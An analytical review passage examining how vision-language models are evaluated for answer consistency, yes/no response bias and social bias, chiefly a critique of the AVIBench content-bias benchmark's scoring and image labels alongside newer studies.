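The figures in the second row are higher because each image had eight shifted versions, and an image counted if the answer changed for any of them. The changes were concentrated on a minority of images, where the answer changed in three or four of the eight versions on average. If the changes had been spread at random, about half of the images would have been affected for GPT-4o. These figures come from 560 images. Repeating the unaltered questions would show how much of the instability is ordinary variation between runs.

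Instability is also a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79 percent of all items correctly, but 89 percent of those where its answer stayed the same under both paraphrasing and image changes, which implies about 66 percent on the rest. A user who gets different answers to two versions of the same question therefore has good reason to check both.

### Consistency in late-2026 models

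Newer models are much more accurate on simple questions but still not fully consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people should find easy, some with images and some with text only. The prompts come in groups of four closely related tasks. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries at all four tasks in a group, their average fell to 86 percent.

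Small error rates add up quickly when a model must answer every prompt in a group correctly. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, has only an 89 percent chance of answering four prompts in a row correctly. Across the 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

The 86 percent figure does not measure sensitivity to wording. Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five recent models had failed at least once in four tries, so the test concentrates on known weaknesses. The related tasks can also differ in content, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would need to paraphrase each question, repeat the original the same number of times, and compare how often the answers change.

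## What do the content-bias questions show about open and proprietary models?

Gemini Pro Vision scored highest of the 16 models on AVIBench's content-bias questions, the only part of the benchmark that included the two proprietary models. GPT-4V scored lower than several small open models, mostly because of how the benchmark averages its scores. A high score doesn't mean that a model treats different groups of people alike.

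### The questions and their expected answers

Each yes/no question comes in ten wordings and ends by telling the model to answer in one word.

| Family | Images | Questions per image | Items | Expected answer (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | 1,200 | 1 | 12,000 | Yes |
| Culture | 800 | 1 | 8,000 | Yes |
| Race | 300 | 5 | 15,000 | No |
| Gender | 1,000 | 2 | 20,000 | No |

The culture images show weddings and funerals in China, Japan, Africa and the United States. The racial questions are about poverty, crime, intelligence, creativity and artistic ability, with 100 photographs for each of three groups that the paper calls Black, White and Yellow. The gender questions cover ten occupations, such as chef and police officer, and ask about men and women separately.

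Zhang and colleagues do not list the expected answers, but the item counts and results suggest what they are. The 12,000 items come from 1,200 unsafe images and ten wordings, so each image has only one question, evidently about the category for which the team collected it. There are no harmless images, so "yes" is always correct. The same reasoning applies to the images of weddings and funerals.

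LLaVA scored 1.00 on both of these families but 0.02 on race and 0.03 on gender. A model that says "yes" to nearly everything would get these scores if the expected answer to the race and gender questions were "no". OpenFlamingo-V2 has almost the same pattern, and it also said "yes" to nearly all the object hallucination questions in earlier tests. Apparently "no" is the expected answer even for artistic ability, the one flattering attribute on the list, because otherwise a model that always said "yes" would score 0.20 on race.

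### The published results

Gemini Pro Vision scored 0.78, followed by ShareGPT4V at 0.74, InstructBLIP at 0.73, LLaVA-1.5 at 0.72 and LLaMA-Adapter V2 at 0.70. GPT-4V scored 0.66, the same as MoE-LLaVA and OpenFlamingo-V2. VPGTrans came last at 0.31. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-4V did worse than some earlier open models, such as LLaMA-Adapter V2.

AVIBench highlights GPT-4V's accuracy of 4 percent on hate and 19 percent on self-harm. The model also recognised American funerals 25 percent more often than Japanese ones and 10 percent more often than African ones (apparently in percentage points). Gemini was about 30 percent more likely to judge Black people to be poor than to judge white people to be poor. It also associated police officers more with men and teachers more with women.

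The 25-point funeral gap is probably real, but the smaller one may be due to chance. Each region has only 100 different funeral images, so if a model recognises about 78 percent of them, GPT-4V's average for the culture family, chance can easily produce a gap of up to 11 points between two regions. GPT-4V may know less about Japanese funerals, or the Japanese images may have been harder to recognise.

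### What a model gains by always saying "yes"

The published score is the average of 11 rows in the results table. Six rows are for unsafe content, three for race, one for culture and one for gender. Since "yes" is the expected answer in seven of them, a model that ignored every question and said "yes" would earn

7/11 = 0.64

The 16 models average 0.62, and five of them score below 0.64. Averaging over items instead would give a score of 0.64 to a model that always said "no", because the race and gender families make up 35,000 of the 55,000 items.

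Weighting the four families equally removes both advantages, because a model that always gives the same answer then scores 0.50, whichever answer it gives. The last column below recalculates the published figures with this weighting. The recalculated scores are not in the paper.

| Model | Unsafe | Culture | Race | Gender | Published score | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
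| ShareGPT4V | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4V | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA-Adapter V2 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| OpenFlamingo-V2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| LLaVA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| VPGTrans | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Always "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
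| Always "no" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

GPT-4V moves up to third place, well ahead of LLaMA-Adapter V2. Gemini is first under either weighting. Zhang and colleagues call LLaVA and OpenFlamingo-V2 the top open models for detecting unsafe content, but both score close to 0.50 when "yes" answers don't get extra weight.

If every reply was "yes" or "no", the results suggest that LLaVA said "yes" to roughly 98 percent of the items, Gemini to 38 percent and GPT-4V to 30 percent. The expected answer was "yes" for 36 percent of the items, so GPT-4V leaned slightly towards "no", which lowers its score on a family with no harmless images.

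Other researchers have measured such tendencies more directly. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) used pairs of nearly identical questions, one correctly answered "yes" and the other "no". They counted how often a model got both right and compared its share of "yes" answers with the correct share. On three of their six tests, LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" more than 90 percent of the time, although about half the correct answers were "no". AVIBench would need similar pairs for this, such as the same question asked about a violent image and a harmless one.

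The tendency to answer "yes" varies with the model and its training. *VaPR* (2025) found that fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes", while models trained with the paper's own method shifted towards "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that text-only models were biased towards "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong biases in both directions, including among current reasoning models. Researchers therefore can't correct AVIBench's results for this tendency by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

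### Accuracy is not the same as bias

A model is biased between two groups if it answers the same question differently for them without a good reason. For the racial questions, the natural measure is

gap = share of "yes" answers for group A − share of "yes" answers for group B

LLaVA's gap is close to zero because it answered "yes" about nearly everyone. It scored 0.02 for all three groups, which is very low accuracy but no sign of unequal treatment. LLaVA-1.5 came fourth in the published ranking, yet it scored 0.74 on photographs of Black people and 0.87 on photographs of white people. This 13-point difference is the largest between those two groups for any of the 16 models, compared with one point for GPT-4V.

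Averages can also hide a large gap on a single attribute. Gemini's fairly even scores of 0.72 for Black people, 0.76 for white people and 0.74 for the third group are each an average over five attributes. A 30-point gap on poverty alone would produce a 6-point gap in the average, so the other four attributes must have partly offset it. Zhang and colleagues do not publish the results for each attribute, so readers cannot check whether GPT-4V's even scores hide a similar gap.

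The same problem affects the gender questions. Gemini's accuracy of 0.94 is the highest of any model, but it still means about 1,200 wrong answers out of 20,000. The paper gives no figures for individual occupations, so these errors could be spread widely or concentrated in a few. In the extreme case, if all of them were about police work suiting men and teaching suiting women, Gemini would have given the stereotyped answer 60 percent of the time on those two questions.

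The gender questions are about an occupation in general, so a model can answer them without looking at the person shown. Half the photographs for each occupation show men and half show women, but the published results do not separate them. Comparing the two halves would show whether seeing a woman at work changes a model's answer.

Gaps between groups are hard to interpret in ordinary photographs because the people also differ in clothing, background and pose. If the photographs of Black people in AVIBench showed poorer neighbourhoods, Gemini's answers might have reflected the surroundings rather than the person's race. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* by editing only the faces. They started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations and made ten versions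 of each, covering five racial groups and two genders.

They then showed five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two versions of the same photograph and asked which person seemed to earn more, which seemed better educated and which seemed safer to approach. The models generally judged that men earned more than women and white people more than Black people, and often ranked Black women lowest. They judged women safer to approach. Because only the faces differed, this is much better evidence of bias than AVIBench's racial scores. The favoured gender also changed with the question, so a single bias score can mislead.

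*Bias in the Picture* (2025) tested models on 1,343 pairs of news images and questions and found that answers more faithful to the image were not necessarily less biased.

### Forcing a one-word answer

Zhang and colleagues report that some models answered neutrally when allowed to reply freely. For example, a model asked about the occupation of chef said that it suited both men and women. The researchers write that when they required a one-word answer, the model "inevitably produces biased responses", but their own results contradict this. "No" is a neutral answer to whether an occupation suits men better, and GPT-4V and Gemini gave the expected answer to more than 90 percent of the gender questions.

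The one-word rule is a bigger problem for the racial questions. These are about what could be true of a person, and almost anyone could be poor. Answering "yes" for everyone may reflect a literal reading of the question, yet AVIBench counts this as prejudice. The most sensible reply is often that a photograph doesn't provide enough information, but the one-word rule doesn't allow that reply.

There is still a good case for forcing a choice. A polite, neutral reply can hide a preference that matters when a company uses the model to rank job applicants, where the output may be a single score or name. Short answers are also easier to grade and compare. Explanations do not necessarily remove bias. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested how five models guessed people's occupations, with and without giving reasons. Race and gender skewed the guesses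 in broadly similar ways in both cases. One small model's explanations used a smile as a reason to call a man an engineer and a woman a homemaker.

Refusals make the choice of format more important for newer models. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) took 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks that ask models to judge people in pictures. GPT-5 refused 49 to 97 percent of them, depending on the benchmark, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81 to 100 percent. Open models often refused too. If AVIBench's grading marked such refusals as wrong, a model could lose points for declining to guess whether a stranger is poor. A better test would count refusals separately and check whether they are more common for some groups than others.

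### Are the unsafe images really unsafe?

AVIBench's unsafe images come from Lexica, which Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe in *UnsafeBench* as a gallery of AI-generated images. Users can search it by keyword, but an image that matches an unsafe keyword may be harmless. Qu and colleagues collected 7,117 Lexica images this way and labelled them by hand, judging 2,216 unsafe and 2,870 safe and setting aside 2,031 as impossible to classify. The labellers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

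Zhang and colleagues collected 200 images for each category but don't describe any human check of the labels. If they relied on search results, many of the images may not match the expected answer. The table compares their results with those of Qu and colleagues, who included safe images and used the F1 score, so false alarms also lowered a model's score.

| Category | Labelled Lexica images judged unsafe | GPT-4V accuracy (AVIBench) | InstructBLIP accuracy (AVIBench) | GPT-4V F1 (Qu and colleagues) | InstructBLIP F1 (Qu and colleagues) |
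|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 10% | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Harassment | 20% | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Self-harm | 24% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Violence | 45% | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sexual | 61% | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Shocking | 72% | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Across six categories, GPT-4V's AVIBench accuracy ranks in nearly the same order as the share of images that people judged unsafe. This would be expected if GPT-4V often said "no" because the image was harmless. Six categories are too few to prove that explanation, and the AVIBench team may have chosen clearer examples than a keyword search would return. The unsafe-image percentages are also approximate, because Qu and colleagues assigned each unsafe image to its main category, regardless of which keyword had found it.

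InstructBLIP beat GPT-4V in every category on AVIBench, but GPT-4V did better in every category when the test included safe images and human labels. GPT-4V's main problem with hate was flagging safe images, not missing hateful ones as its 4 percent suggests. Across real and AI-generated images, it wrongly flagged more than 40 percent of the safe ones and missed 14 percent of the hateful ones. It also missed some neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols.

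The two tests used different questions. Qu and colleagues asked GPT-4V whether an image was safe, using three prompts, two of which defined the unsafe content. They took the majority answer and counted refusals as "unsafe". AVIBench's questions named a category in a word or two without defining it. Even so, the 4 percent figure is poor evidence that GPT-4V could not recognise hateful images.

### Images that other researchers cannot check

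Zhang and colleagues say they will not publicly share the content-bias images and will use them only for online testing. This caution is reasonable because the set contains disturbing material and photographs of people linked to insulting questions. Keeping the images private also makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test.

Outside researchers cannot relabel the unsafe images, compare the backgrounds in images of different racial groups, or run the same test on a new model. They can collect similar images by following the paper's description, but a different score might then reflect the new images rather than a change in the models.

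Other teams share comparable material. Qu and colleagues offer their images on request for research. The public benchmark *VLBiasBench* (2024) avoids photographing real people by using 46,848 generated images. It contains both open-ended and closed questions, so researchers can compare a model's answers in the two formats.

### Social bias in newer models

To get around refusals, Hirota and colleagues presented a face as the user's own photograph and asked for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person, instead of asking models to judge the person in the picture. If the characters' jobs varied with the user's race or gender, the model was using information that should not have mattered. None of the five models they checked for refusals declined these requests.

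AVIBench tested 16 open and four proprietary models. Stories for men more often featured mechanics, and stories for women more often featured nurses. AVIBench scored the differences from 0, for none, to 100. On gender, GPT-5 scored 14.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14.3, while the open models ranged from 21.4 to 48.0. GPT-4o scored 26.3, worse than several open models. On race, all four proprietary models scored lower than every open one, though GPT-4o did so by less than a point.

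The proprietary models had no such clear advantage when explaining a technical term. GPT-5 scored 3.6 for gender differences in how technical its explanations were, and 11 of the 16 open models scored lower. A small score may not indicate bias, because a limited number of answers will differ somewhat between groups by chance.

Hirota and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are less biased overall but not free of bias. Their evidence is stronger than AVIBench's, because AVIBench covers only two proprietary models and rewards particular answers instead of equal treatment. However, both their study and the one by Chen and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier.
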